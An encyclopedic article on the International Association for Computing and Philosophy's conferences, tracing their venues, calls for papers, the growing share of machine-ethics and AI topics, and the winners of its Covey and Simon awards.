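# The annual conferences of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy and their changing themes

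## How the conferences began and where they have met

The International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) is a professional association for philosophers, computer scientists and scholars in neighbouring fields. It mainly runs conferences and awards prizes, and its *Constitution* (2022) lists both among its activities. Its members discuss what computation is, whether a machine could think, how software changes science, and what people owe one another when they build and use computers. The conferences are older than the association and began with a workshop on teaching software in March 1986, eighteen years before IACAP had a ratified constitution. IACAP has held one conference a year since 2011, except in 2020.

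In this field, computer ethics is the study of moral questions that arise from people's use of computers, such as privacy and access, while machine ethics is the study of whether and how machines could follow moral rules or count as moral agents. If a hospital uses a program to decide which patients a doctor sees first, a computer ethicist might ask whether the hospital may share patients' records with the program's maker, or who is responsible for a bad ranking. A machine ethicist might ask whether engineers could build a duty of fairness into the program, and whether the program could ever deserve blame for breaking it.

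IACAP's topic headings do not separate machine ethics from information and computer ethics. An older list of conference topics had an entry for "Information and Computer Ethics". The present list, on IACAP's *About us* page, has "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, Computation, Information, and Robotics", which is wide enough for both. So a larger share of ethics work at a conference is not by itself evidence that machine ethics grew.

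An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. The usual example is a self-driving car, which both kinds of ethicist study. The philosophy of information is the study of what information is and how it relates to meaning, truth and knowledge. The epistemology of machine learning, a newer and narrower field, studies what people can know or explain with systems that learn from data. At the conferences, a track is a topic heading under which organisers invite, review or group papers, and a symposium is a session on one subject that its own organisers propose and run.

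### From teaching software to an association

The fullest account of the conferences' origins is IACAP's *History*, which begins with Leibniz and Turing. The more direct precursor was Patrick Suppes, whose logic program VALID showed in the 1970s what computers might do for philosophy teaching. Personal computers then made this practical for ordinary departments. In 1984 a conference on the teaching of philosophy at the University of Toledo included sessions on "Computers and Philosophy Teaching". The American Association of Philosophy Teachers, which had sponsored the conference, followed it with a panel in spring 1985 at a regional meeting of the American Philosophical Association, where the speakers compared logic programs.

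Discussions after that panel led to the first conference devoted solely to philosophy and computers, held at Cleveland State University on 22 and 23 March 1986. It was called "Workshop for Developers of CAI in Philosophy". CAI stood for computer-assisted instruction, software that helps teach a subject. The association describes the sessions' approach as "nuts and bolts".

As more philosophers acquired computers, some began to use them in research as well as in class, and the conference topics widened from teaching to the whole "computational turn", the association's phrase for the growing role of computing in philosophy. The meeting moved to Michigan State University in 1987, Dartmouth in 1988, Carnegie Mellon in 1989, Stanford in 1990 and Southern Connecticut State University in 1991. Its name varied between "Computers and Philosophy" and "Computing and Philosophy" (CAP) before the second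 became standard. The organisers included the Cleveland workshop in their count, so the 2000 meeting is the fifteenth in IACAP's list of past meetings.

The location of the 1992 meeting is uncertain. The association's history lists it as the University of Central Florida in Orlando, but its list of meetings gives "Southern Florida State University". An older version of IACAP's list has the same wording, but the current version probably copied it, so the repetition adds little support. Orlando is more likely, if only because whoever wrote that entry knew the city.

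From 1993 until 2000, the conference met every August at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, except in 1998, when it joined the 20th World Congress of Philosophy. Robert Cavalier, whom IACAP considers its founder, had become executive director in all but title by 1990, and the conference gained a more formal steering committee when it moved to Pittsburgh. A western branch opened at Oregon State University in January 2001, and for two years the conference met in Oregon in winter and in Pittsburgh in summer.

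Then the conferences went abroad. Between August 2002 and October 2010 the association listed 24 regional meetings in four series.

| Series | Meetings | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| North America (NA-CAP) | 9 | Carnegie Mellon (2002, 2004, 2010), Oregon State (2003, 2005), Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (2006), Loyola (2007), Indiana (2008, 2009) |
| Europe (E-CAP) | 8 | Glasgow (2003), Pavia (2004), Mälardalen (2005), Norwegian University of Science and Technology (2006), Twente (2007), Montpellier (2008), Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (2009), Technische Universität München (2010) |
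| Asia-Pacific (AP-CAP) | 5 | Australian National University (2003), Chulalongkorn (2005, 2007), National Institute of Advanced Studies, Bangalore (2008), Tokyo (2009) |
| Latin America (LA-CAP) | 2 | National University of Mexico, UNAM (June and November 2009) |

The Munich meeting of October 2010 is missing from the older list, which may mean only that nobody had updated that part of it.

IACAP's constitution dates from 2004, in the middle of this expansion, but the association took much longer to reach its present form. In a notice about its administration as of 15 January 2012, IACAP (2012) still described its task as "to oversee the formation of a democratic professional association". It was working on a charter and on becoming a non-profit corporation. IACAP (2012) announced an amended constitution that October, and the constitution was revised again in January 2022. The January 2012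 notice lists Mariarosaria Taddeo as president and Anthony Beavers as a former president, but according to the association's history, Beavers held the office until 2013. One of these years may be a typing error.

By 2009 there were five regional meetings in a single year. The association decided to merge the regional series into one annual conference after the North American conference of July 2010, as the presidency passed from Luciano Floridi to Beavers. The first merged conference took place in Aarhus, Denmark, in July 2011.

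The merger makes themes easier to follow because there is now one call and one programme a year instead of several. It also reduced the conferences' geographic range. No annual meeting since the merger has been held in the Asia-Pacific region, where the last listed conference was in Tokyo in 2009. Latin America has had one, in Mexico City in 2019.

### The annual meetings since 2011

IACAP's current list has only dates and a city for most of these years. The hosts in the table come from the older list, the association's calls and award notices, and the universities. A dash in the host column means that neither the association's list nor the other notices give a host for that year.

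| Year | Dates | City | Host institution | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4–6 July | Aarhus, Denmark | University of Aarhus | none |
| 2012 | 2–6 July | Birmingham, England | University of Birmingham | AISB |
| 2013 | 15–17 July | College Park, Maryland | – | none |
| 2014 | 2–4 July | Thessaloniki, Greece | – (organiser from Anatolia College/ACT) | none |
| 2015 | 22–25 June | Newark, Delaware | – | CEPE |
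| 2016 | 14–17 June | Ferrara, Italy | – | none |
| 2017 | 26–28 June | Stanford, California | McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Stanford University | none |
| 2018 | 21–23 June | Warsaw, Poland | – | none |
| 2019 | 5–7 June | Mexico City, Mexico | Institute of Mathematics, UNAM (for one special track) | none |
| 2021 | 5–9 July | Hamburg, Germany (online) | University of Hamburg | CEPE |
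| 2022 | 22–24 July | Santa Clara, California | Santa Clara University | none |
| 2023 | 3–5 July | Prague, Czech Republic | – | none |
| 2024 | 8–10 July | Eugene, Oregon | University of Oregon | none |
| 2025 | 1–3 July | Enschede, Netherlands | University of Twente | AISB |
| 2026 | 15–17 July (announced) | Lawrence, Kansas | Center for Cyber Social Dynamics, University of Kansas | none |

The first two meetings were in Europe. Since 2012, the conference has alternated between Europe and North America. There was no conference in 2020, and IACAP gave neither of its two awards that year. Because of that gap, Europe, which hosted in even years through 2018, has hosted in odd years since 2021.

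The 2021 conference is the only one in the table that nobody had to travel to. The original call, issued by IACAP and its partner society, INSEIT, gave Hamburg as the location and set a deadline of 1 October 2020. The whole conference was then held on Zoom, according to the University of Hamburg's *CEPE/IACAP 2021* (2021). In June 2021 the organisers counted 91 papers, 5 panels and 31 sessions, with more than 170 registered contributors. They charged no fee because a payment system would have been more trouble than it was worth. INSEIT's *CEPE/IACAP Joint Conference 2021* confirms the online format in the past tense. IACAP's own list gives only Hamburg as the location.

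The Lawrence row is less certain because it records a firm plan, with no report that the conference took place. IACAP (2025) announced the dates in its call for abstracts, the listing in PhilEvents' *IACAP 2026* adds the name of the host centre, and registration opened on 1 April 2026. These notices and the keynote announcements all predate the event, and the association's list of meetings still refers to Lawrence in the future tense. The same list gives no venue for 2027, but if the alternation holds, that year's conference will be in Europe.

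### What hosts and partners bring

IACAP runs these meetings with local organisers, and often with another society, rather than from a permanent office. The local organisers and the partner society can both affect what people talk about.

Four of the fifteen meetings were joint. In 2012 and 2025, IACAP met with the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), which dates from 1964. AISB describes itself as the largest artificial intelligence (AI) society in the United Kingdom, so a joint programme would naturally include plenty of AI. In 2015 and 2021, IACAP met with Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE), a conference series that the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT) has run since 1997. CEPE focuses on the ethics of computing and information, while IACAP covers all aspects of computing.

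Sources disagree on the date of the first joint meeting, which was held with AISB at Birmingham in honour of Alan Turing. The University of Twente's *Philosophy of Computing and AI Conference at UT in July 2025* (2025) dates it to 2007. IACAP dates it to 2012, which must be right because that was the centenary of Turing's birth. Twente hosted the European regional conference in 2007, which may explain the error.

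A partner can change how a conference chooses its papers as well as what they are about. At Enschede in 2025, the organisers of each accepted symposium could issue their own call and arrange their own reviews. Six of the nine symposia were open to outside submissions and three had a closed list of speakers. All nine had AI in their titles. Individual talks, posters and workshops went through a separate call. In the proceedings, Gaudl, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *AISB IACAP Convention 2025*, list the six open symposia under the heading "Tracks", so "track" and "symposium" can mean the same thing. The day before the conference, 4TU.ethics held a workshop on AI and neurotechnology at the university, which also served as the formal opening.

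Local hosts also influence what the conferences cover, most plainly in Mexico City in 2019. The Institute of Mathematics at UNAM sponsored and hosted a one-day track on distributed computing and epistemic logic. In distributed computing, several processors work on a problem together, though each may have only part of the information. Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge, and researchers use it to design such systems and to prove that some tasks are impossible for them. Sergio Rajsbaum of the institute organised the track with Alexandru Baltag of the University of Amsterdam. Of the eight confirmed participants, two worked at the institute and four in Amsterdam. A rise in logic papers in 2019 would be weak evidence of a trend, because much of it came from one institute and its contacts.

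The hosts' influence is harder to measure elsewhere. Patrick Lin, who directed the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University, organised the 2017 meeting, and the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society hosted it, according to the centre's notice, *International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) Annual Meeting*. Vincent C. Müller, a philosopher of AI who then taught at Anatolia College, organised the 2014 conference in Thessaloniki, according to IACAP's *2026 Simon Award Winner* page. Judith Simon's research group for ethics in information technology organised the Hamburg conference, whose guiding theme was the philosophy and ethics of AI. Each of these organisers would probably tilt a conference towards ethics or AI, but a society also chooses its hosts, and a growing interest in AI among members would make an AI-minded host more attractive.

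This makes the joint years, taken alone, weak evidence of changes in IACAP's own interests. For example, a rise in AI papers between 2024 and 2025 might reflect AISB's arrival more than any change within IACAP. The eleven meetings that IACAP held without a partner society are better evidence, provided one allows for the host's influence.

CEPE, a sister series to IACAP's conferences, will next meet in Turku, Finland, on 26–28 May 2027, with ethics and AI as its theme. The University of Turku's *CEPE 2027* page lists INSEIT as the organiser, in collaboration with a research team from the Ionian University. The theme suggests that IACAP is not alone in turning towards AI, however large that turn proves to be.

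There are three kinds of evidence for such a turn: calls for papers and programmes, keynotes and awards, and published volumes. A call shows what the organisers hoped to receive, though a heading in it may have drawn few papers or none, and a programme shows what they accepted and how much room they gave it. Keynotes and awards are chosen by a small number of people and are good evidence of whom the association wanted to honour. But a prize for a senior scholar often rewards work from decades earlier, so it can lag well behind what conference speakers are discussing. Only the published volumes give the arguments at length. Most are selections that editors picked and authors revised after the conference, so a subject that filled several sessions can be missing from the book.

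## What the calls for papers and programmes show

IACAP's topic lists changed gradually, even in years when AI was changing fast. IACAP (2017) listed 17 topics for the Stanford meeting, including "Artificial Intelligence" and "Automated Warfare", and IACAP (2018) used the same 17 for Warsaw. Reusing a list is easy, so the match is poor evidence that members' interests did not change.

IACAP listed 15 topics for its 2023 conference in Prague. Ten were the same as before apart from spelling and punctuation, and most of the others had moved towards machine learning and the moral position of machines. IACAP's 2026 call has 16 regular tracks, most with new or reworded headings.

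| Subject | 2017 and 2018 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Artificial Intelligence | Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning | Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence |
| Data and learning systems | Ethics and Epistemology of Big Data | Algorithmic Opacity and Bias | Epistemological Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Computing |
| Weapons | Automated Warfare | Autonomous Weapon Systems | no heading |
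| Artificial life | Artificial Life | Artificial Life and Moral Agency | Philosophy of Artificial Life and Biologically Inspired Computing |
| Information | Philosophy of Information; Philosophy of Information Technology | the same two | Philosophy of Information and Information Technology |
| Mind | Philosophy of Mind | no heading, but a special track | SIG: Mind and Machines |

"Opacity" in the 2023 list refers to systems whose workings people cannot follow, and "SIG" stands for special interest group. The words "artificial intelligence" appear in one of 17 headings in 2017, one of 15 in 2023 and three of 16 in 2026. Over the same period, the two headings on information became one.

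The track headings are only a rough guide to what the talks are about. IACAP asks people who submit a 2026 abstract to pick the closest track, which it uses to assign reviewers and start grouping the papers. A talk on who answers for a robot's mistakes could go under ethics or robotics. IACAP dropped the weapons heading in 2026, but a paper on weapons would still fit under "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, Computation, Information, and Robotics".

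IACAP also began asking for shorter submissions. In 2017 it wanted papers of 3,000 to 6,000 words, and in 2018 it lowered the minimum to 2,000. In 2023 and 2026 it asked for abstracts of up to 1,000 words. People can write an abstract on a new subject in a few days, so the later programmes could probably cover recent developments sooner than the earlier ones.

### Themes and special tracks

In some years the organisers also declared a theme or added a special track. The 2013 meeting in College Park had the theme "Minds, Machines and Morals", well before generative AI became a topic at the conferences.

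The special track of 2017 had more to do with politics. The United States had barred travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, and IACAP was due to meet in California that June. In response, its executive board added a track on information technology and democracy, announcing it on 15 February with a deadline one month later. The suggested topics included fake news, trolling, voter verification and online civil disobedience. All of these belong to computer ethics, and the board did not mention AI in any of them. Two years later, the special track in Mexico City was on distributed computing and epistemic logic, the local host's field.

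AI became the guiding theme in 2021, at the joint meeting with CEPE. In IACAP's published call, the organisers distinguished strong AI, machines with minds or general intelligence like ours, from weak AI, which does particular tasks. They thought debates about strong AI swung between utopian and nightmarish visions, while weak AI raised duller but more pressing questions. Their examples were automated decisions, crime prediction, facial recognition, deep fakes and Covid-19 tracing apps. They also welcomed other subjects in the philosophy of computing and computer ethics. CEPE/IACAP's *Session Program* (2021) lists a session on "Ethics and Automated Warfare", a subject that also appears in the calls.

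The 2023 conference in Prague had two special tracks. One was on the ethics of autonomous military robots, including robots that could carry out a lethal attack without human consent. The organisers justified this track by the use of AI in current wars. The choice of topic may also owe something to the host, CEVAST at the Czech Academy of Sciences, which specialises in the ethics of technology. The other track came from the special interest group on minds and machines, which asked whether generative AI had "finally settled the debate on whether machines can think". In an afternoon practical session, people tried out ChatGPT, Claude and Bing Chat on formal logic, code, literature searches and classroom tasks, much as philosophers had compared teaching software at the Cleveland workshop 37 years earlier.

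None of the three special tracks in the 2026 call is mainly about machine ethics:

- "Automation in Science" is about computational methods that do work only people used to do, in fields from biology to particle physics.
- "Epistemology of ML" is about what machine learning contributes to knowledge, in science and also in policy-making and finance.
- "Pragmatics of LLMs" is about how philosophers themselves should use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, in research, in teaching and with colleagues.

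Between 2023 and 2026, the special tracks moved from weapons and thinking machines towards knowledge and professional conduct, though AI remained their common subject.

### Counting the papers at Ferrara

A programme, unlike a topic list, gives an idea of how many papers covered each topic. The programme for the June 2016 meeting in Ferrara, IACAP's *The International Association for Computing and Philosophy 2016 Annual Meeting* (2016), contains titles and abstracts for 40 contributed papers, in addition to the keynotes and symposia.

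The rule for the count is that a paper's title must point to the ethics, responsibility or autonomy of robots, weapons, learning systems or other artificial agents. The abstract settles doubtful cases. Nine papers fit:

- Anne Gerdes, "Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Responsibility Gaps"
- Don Berkich, "On the Feasibility of Autonomous Artificial Agents"
- Frances Grodzinsky and two co-authors, "Applying a Social-Relational Model to Explore the Curious Case of hitchBOT"
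- Owen King, "Integrating Responsibility into the Training Data for Machine Learning Systems"
- Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin, "Robots, Ethics, and Intimacy: The Need for Scientific Research"
- Anna Wilks, "Robotic Responsibility"
- Ioan Muntean and Don Howard, "Generalized Moral Agency: Artificial Moral Functionalism and Moral Behaviorism"
- Migle Laukyte, "Against Human Exceptionalism: Environmental Ethics and Machine Question"
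- Thomas M. Powers and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, "Towards a Prescriptive Deontological Non-monotonic Machine Ethics"

Two of these are debatable. The title of the paper on HitchBOT, a robot that relied on strangers for lifts across Europe and North America, does not mention ethics. Only the abstract shows that the paper is about the moral status people give such robots and the duties of their developers. Berkich's paper is as much about consciousness as about autonomy. Without these two papers, the count is seven, or 17.5%.

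Four other papers nearly qualify. Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic and Gaetana Sapienza proposed adding explicit ethical analysis to a formal method for ranking technical options, but people use that method and it is hardly an agent. Michele Rapoport asked how automation affects the making of a home. Steve McKinlay and Teresa Numerico questioned the knowledge people get from large data sets and algorithms, and McKinlay raised ethical issues only as starting points for further work. Including all four would raise the count to 13, or 32.5%.

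A keyword search would identify the conferences' themes less accurately than a reader would. For example, "autonomy" occurs in the title of a paper by Alexis Elder, who argued that texting and instant messaging are good for friendships.

The other 31 papers fall into five rough groups:

| Subject at Ferrara, 2016 | Papers | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics, responsibility or autonomy of artificial agents | 9 | 22.5% |
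| Logic and the nature of computation | 6 | 15% |
| Information | 3 | 7.5% |
| Mind, cognition and perception | 5 | 12.5% |
| Models, data and explanation in science | 6 | 15% |
| People's use of digital technology, including privacy and security | 11 | 27.5% |

Some papers fit more than one neighbouring group. Marcello D'Agostino's "Logic, Semantic Information, and Computational Complexity", for instance, is counted here under logic but would fit equally well under information. Logic, information and mind together had 14 papers, compared with nine on the ethics and autonomy of machines. The largest single group was on how people use digital technology. It was mostly the older kind of computer ethics, covering online anonymity, privacy law, distraction and choices in video games.

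Contributed papers at Ferrara ran in two parallel sessions of 20 papers each. All nine papers on machine ethics were in Session B, five of them on Thursday morning, while Session A had nearly all the papers on logic, information and mind. Machine ethics had a solid place at the meeting, but someone who stayed in Session A throughout would have heard none of the nine.

Only one of the 40 titles, King's, mentions machine learning. King worried that a system trained on irresponsible judgements would probably make irresponsible judgements itself. King's example was software that labels what a person in a photograph is doing without sufficient grounds. King thought more carefully prepared training data might prevent this but might also slow the technology down.

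### What the speakers disagreed about

Five of the nine papers are about machine ethics in the strict sense. The speakers disagreed about whether a machine could be morally responsible. Berkich argued that nobody can describe a computational solution to the problem of conscious experience, and that this also bears on responsibility, because an unconscious machine could be an agent but not an autonomous or morally responsible one. Wilks thought a humanoid robot could never be responsible alone, but could share responsibility with the people who design and operate it, as a member of a group with a joint commitment. Muntean and Howard went further, treating virtues as dispositions to behave in certain ways, which makes it easier to count an artificial agent as a moral one.

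The main question is whether responsibility requires an inner life. Berkich believed it does, in which case better behaviour will never make a robot responsible. Gerdes argued on practical grounds that war requires a strong notion of responsibility that leaves no gaps, so people should not hand lethal decisions to autonomous weapons.

Powers and Ganascia were more interested in how to program a machine to follow moral rules. They began with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They objected to treating it as the foundation of machine ethics because it rests on the assumption that only consequences matter. Inspired by Kant, they wanted a machine ethics that would prescribe what to do on the basis of duties.

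Duties have exceptions, and ordinary logic handles exceptions badly. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more (if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊢ φ). "One must keep every promise" and "I promised to come to lunch" together imply that I must come to lunch, and they still imply it after I learn that a friend has collapsed in the street. In a non-monotonic logic, an earlier conclusion may no longer follow once new information is added.

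Powers and Ganascia wrote their examples in Answer Set Programming, a language with this feature. A toy rule of the kind, not one of theirs, would be:

`keep(P) :- promise(P), not exception(P).`

The program derives that I must keep promise P if P is a promise and nothing in the program shows that P is an exception. If someone adds the fact that lunch is an exception, the program no longer derives a duty to come to lunch. The software computes "answer sets", which are sets of conclusions that the rules support when taken together. A program may have several answer sets or none, so it can represent a conflict between two duties.

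This handles the form of moral exceptions well, but someone still has to decide what the exceptions are. Kant is also an awkward source for this approach, because he held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Powers and Ganascia offered several worked cases and a framework for later development, but did not attempt a complete system.

David Danks and Heather Roff organised a three-hour symposium on automated conflict, with Ugo Pagallo and Mariarosaria Taddeo as the other participants. They defined the subject broadly to include autonomous weapons, war-gaming and battle-management software, and hostile acts that fall short of war. It also covered cyber-attacks and mass surveillance, which need some automation because of their speed or scale.

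Danks and Roff complained that earlier debates had mostly asked whether such technologies are morally or legally permissible. They argued that AI changes the rules, norms and practices of conflict, and so creates new moral problems. Asking only whether an autonomous weapon is permissible takes those rules as fixed. If software on both sides reacted within milliseconds, a requirement that an officer weigh each response might be impossible to meet, even if each weapon were lawful when examined alone. Danks and Roff proposed to use the symposium to look for such problems, and the abstract does not yet give an example of one.

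The other five symposia covered computation in neuroscience, logic and the mind, the ethics of big data, the philosophy of computer science, and embodied cognition. Only the symposium on automated conflict clearly fits the rule, though the one on big data, which included predictive policing, comes close. Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato, who ran the symposium on logic and the mind, remarked drily that deep learning was "all the rage" and that, if one believed the press, superhuman machines were a few years away.

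IACAP's *International Association for Computing and Philosophy* (2016), the web version of the programme, also lists a session by Johnny Hartz Søraker, "SuchThatCast | Behind the Philosophy", that the version with abstracts omits. The count excludes that session and the Lightning Rounds, which were five-minute talks on any topic the speaker chose.

Weighting by time makes little difference. The 40 papers had half an hour each and the six symposia had 18.5 hours in total, making 38.5 hours altogether. The nine papers and the symposium on conflict took up 7.5 of those hours, or about 19%.

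### After Ferrara

The count omits the regional meetings before 2011 and the annual programmes of 2012, 2017, 2018, 2023 and 2026, so it cannot show whether Ferrara's 22.5% was high or low for its time. Comparing Ferrara with an equally full programme from another year would help. IACAP posted programmes for Stanford and Warsaw, and anyone could apply the same rule to them.

The rule does work for parts of the Enschede meeting of 2025. AISB's *1-3 July 2025, University of Twente, NL* (2025) has the titles of all nine symposia, and five of them fit. These were on the moral and legal alignment of AI, AI and animals, justice and human control in medical AI, companionship with generative AI, and the values in AI systems.

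A sixth, "Reimagining AI Agents: Artificial, Angelic, or Adversarial Intelligences?", is a doubtful case. Of the remaining three, one was about knowledge in medical AI, one about knowledge in AI more generally, and one about teaching.

The record of individual papers is only partial. *IACAP/AISB Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI 2025* (Gaudl, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) contains 24 papers besides the introductions. Judging by their titles, about 17 fit the rule and five more are doubtful.

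| Meeting | Items counted | Total | Fit the rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara 2016 | contributed papers | 40 | 9 | 22.5% |
| Ferrara 2016 | symposia | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Enschede 2025 | symposia | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Enschede 2025 | published papers from three symposia | 24 | about 17 | about 71% |
| NA-CAP and E-CAP before 2011; 2012, 2017, 2018, 2023, 2026 | not counted | – | – | – |

The two figures for papers are not comparable. All 24 published papers come from the symposia on alignment, animals and medical AI, each about a moral question, so a high share was nearly certain. Comparing the symposia themselves is fairer, and there the share rose from one in six to five in nine. But these numbers are very small, and the partner in 2025 was an AI society. The individual talks that ran alongside the symposia could also have had quite a different mix.

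The 2025 titles are better evidence of what kind of machine people had in mind. At Ferrara, four of the nine papers were about robots or weapons. At Enschede, none of the nine symposium titles or 24 paper titles mentions robots or weapons, while seven of the paper titles mention language models. Much of the work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act according to human values or the law, is machine ethics in the strict sense. Simon Münker, for instance, gave language models moral questionnaires to look for cultural bias. The medical papers are mostly about how doctors and patients keep control of the tools, which is closer to computer ethics.

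Evidence for the years between is sparse. The final schedule for Santa Clara (IACAP, 2022) lists a first symposium on the philosophy of virtual space, with talks on ageing and on "informational ecology". An attendee at Prague a year later sensed an "old vs. new guard" division throughout the meeting, and described it from memory in *IACAP23 recap* (2023), on a blog of the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS). Several members of the old guard complained that AI ethics was spreading at the expense of the philosophy of information. The attendee was unsure whether this would outlast the current enthusiasm for AI.

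Apart from the award talks, the same attendee picked out four sessions: one on machine learning as a method of approximation, one on AI as a technology for gaining knowledge, one on continental philosophy of information, and a symposium on Alan Turing and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. None was about ethics. The selection may only reflect one person's taste, but it suggests that the subjects the old guard cared about were still on the programme while they complained.

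Some participants changed subjects. At Ferrara, Luca Rivelli spoke in Session A about complex systems that take too much work to break down into parts, and how that affects scientific explanation. In the 2025 proceedings, Rivelli has a paper on the limits of purely data-driven AI ethics.

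## Who gave the keynotes and won the awards

In July 2023, IACAP gave its prize for senior scholars to Oron Shagrir, who studies what computation is, while some longtime members in Prague were complaining about the spread of AI ethics. The previous winner, Shannon Vallor, was an ethicist. IACAP's awards turned towards ethics for a few years, but have since gone mostly to people who work on computation, simulation or the epistemology of machine learning.

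### How the awards work

The Covey Award is for senior scholars with a substantial record of innovative research in computing and philosophy. It is named after Preston Covey, a former head of the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon, where the conference met for most of the 1990s. The University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy Professor honoured with prestigious award* (2022) dates the award to 2008, but a call for applications, *The Covey Award and Goldberg Graduate Award* (2007), went out in February 2007. The first listed winner is Edward Zalta, in 2009.

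The Herbert A. Simon Award, which began in 2010, is for early-career researchers whose work is likely to change debates in the field. IACAP's *The Covey Award* also lists winners of the Goldberg award for graduate students, which came with $500, but the list stops in 2014.

A candidate's own institution or other scholars in the field can make a nomination. For the 2019 Simon Award, nominators sent names with a CV or web address to Steve McKinlay, according to *Herbert A. Simon Award for Outstanding Research in Computing and Philosophy* (2018), a notice from ILLC, Amsterdam's logic institute. Nominations now go through an online form to an awards committee chaired by Tom Powers of the University of Delaware, which Lundgren, in *Call for Nominations*, described as "newly-formed" for the 2025 round. The committee makes a recommendation and IACAP's executive board decides. The Simon Award's limit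 of ten years after the PhD is now a guideline, and nominators can argue for an exception.

Winners normally give a keynote at that year's conference. In 2021, when the meeting was online, IACAP offered the Simon winner a modest honorarium and a plaque instead of travel and lodging, according to ILLC's *Herbert A. Simon Award for Outstanding Research in Computing & Philosophy* (2021). The board can choose winners well in advance, and Scoop's *University of Canterbury Turing expert wins international award* (2015) announced Jack Copeland's 2016 Covey Award 15 months before the Ferrara meeting.

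### The winners and their fields

IACAP does not list the winners' fields. The fields in the table come from award announcements and keynotes where possible, and otherwise from the work for which each winner is best known.

| Year | Covey Award | Main field | Simon Award | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Edward Zalta | Metaphysics and logic | – | – |
| 2010 | John Searle | Mind and language | Mariarosaria Taddeo | Information ethics and trust |
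| 2011 | Terrell Bynum | Computer ethics | John Sullins | Robot ethics |
| 2012 | Luciano Floridi | Philosophy of information | Patrick Allo | Logic and information |
| 2013 | Margaret Boden | AI, mind and creativity | Judith Simon | Knowledge and trust in computing |
| 2014 | Selmer Bringsjord | Logic-based AI | Gualtiero Piccinini | Computation and mind |
| 2015 | William Rapaport | AI and philosophy of computer science | Michael Rescorla | Computation and mind |
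| 2016 | Jack Copeland | History of computing, logic | Marcin Miłkowski | Computational models of mind |
| 2017 | Raymond Turner | Philosophy of computer science | Andrea Scarantino | Information and emotion |
| 2018 | Deborah Johnson | Computer ethics | Thomas King | Ethics of AI, AI and crime |
| 2019 | John Weckert | Ethics of technology | Juan Durán | Computer simulation |
| 2021 | Helen Nissenbaum | Privacy | Carissa Véliz | Privacy |
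| 2022 | Shannon Vallor | Ethics of technology | Björn Lundgren | Ethics of technology |
| 2023 | Oron Shagrir | Nature of computation | Kathleen Creel | Ethics and epistemology of machine learning |
| 2024 | Johannes Lenhard | Computer simulation | Corey Maley | Nature of computation |
| 2025 | Vincent C. Müller | Philosophy and ethics of AI | Emily Sullivan | Epistemology of machine learning |
| 2026 | Gualtiero Piccinini | Computation and mind | Tom Sterkenburg | Epistemology of machine learning |

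Of the nine Covey Award winners up to 2017, only Bynum is mainly an ethicist, though Floridi has written a good deal on ethics. The next four winners all worked on the ethics of technology. Of the four since then, only Müller works on ethics, and Müller is just as interested in whether machines can think.

In a random ordering of the 17 Covey winners, at least four of the five ethicists would appear in a row only about one time in 37, so the cluster is probably not luck. But a small board chooses the winners, and its members may have honoured one field for a few years and then decided that other fields deserved a turn.

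The cluster is also poor evidence that machine ethics was growing, because on the whole the board was honouring careers in computer ethics. Johnson published one of the first computer ethics textbooks in 1985, 33 years before the award, and had written about AI and robots only more recently. When Vallor won, IACAP mentioned a current project on gaps in responsibility for autonomous systems, but Vallor's best-known book is about technology and human virtue. Nissenbaum is known for work on privacy.

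Eight of the 17 senior winners have also won the Barwise Prize, which the American Philosophical Association gives for lifelong contributions to philosophy and computing. Johnson won it in 2004 and Nissenbaum in 2014. Its first winner, in 2002, was Patrick Suppes, whose logic program helped inspire the first conferences.

The Simon Award ought to follow new work more quickly. Sullins, the 2011 winner, is known for asking when a robot counts as a moral agent, which is machine ethics in the strict sense. From 2012 to 2017 the winners worked on logic, knowledge, information and the mind. The award then returned to AI with King, who studied how AI could play a part in crime and how the law could respond. King's doctorate was on a non-monotonic logic of duties, close to the method that Powers and Ganascia had presented at Ferrara two years earlier.

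Véliz and Lundgren, who won in 2021 and 2022, are both ethicists, and Lundgren had led a project on self-driving cars. Creel, Sullivan and Sterkenburg all study machine learning, each focusing less on ethics than the one before. Maley, who won between Creel and Sullivan, instead wants a theory of computation that covers digital machines, analogue machines and brains without counting everything as a computer.

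The winners also come from a fairly close-knit group. Eight of the 29 people IACAP listed on its 2018 programme committee had already won one of the two awards, and a ninth, Vallor, won in 2022. Lundgren was IACAP's vice-president by the time of the 2025 call. This is normal in a small field, but it makes the awards better evidence of what IACAP's active members respect than of what philosophers of computing in general are doing.

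### Three ideas about machine learning

Creel studies what happens when many institutions rely on the same algorithm. Suppose three employers each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, 0.2³ = 0.8% of applicants will receive three rejections. If they use the same software on the same information, 20% will. Each employer still rejects 20%, so an inspector who checked them one at a time would not notice the difference.

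Creel has also argued that arbitrary decisions by algorithms are wrong at scale. One employer with a silly rule does limited harm because applicants can try elsewhere, but the same rule used by every employer could keep someone out of work altogether. The 0.8% figure exaggerates the contrast, since three human managers would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. To measure the harm the shared software does, one would have to compare its decisions with those separate managers would have made.

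Sullivan proposes that machine learning models are a kind of toy model, a drastically simplified one that people use to understand something more complicated. In Thomas Schelling's well-known toy model of segregation, for example, households on a grid move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. No real city works this way, but the model shows how segregation could arise without anyone wanting it.

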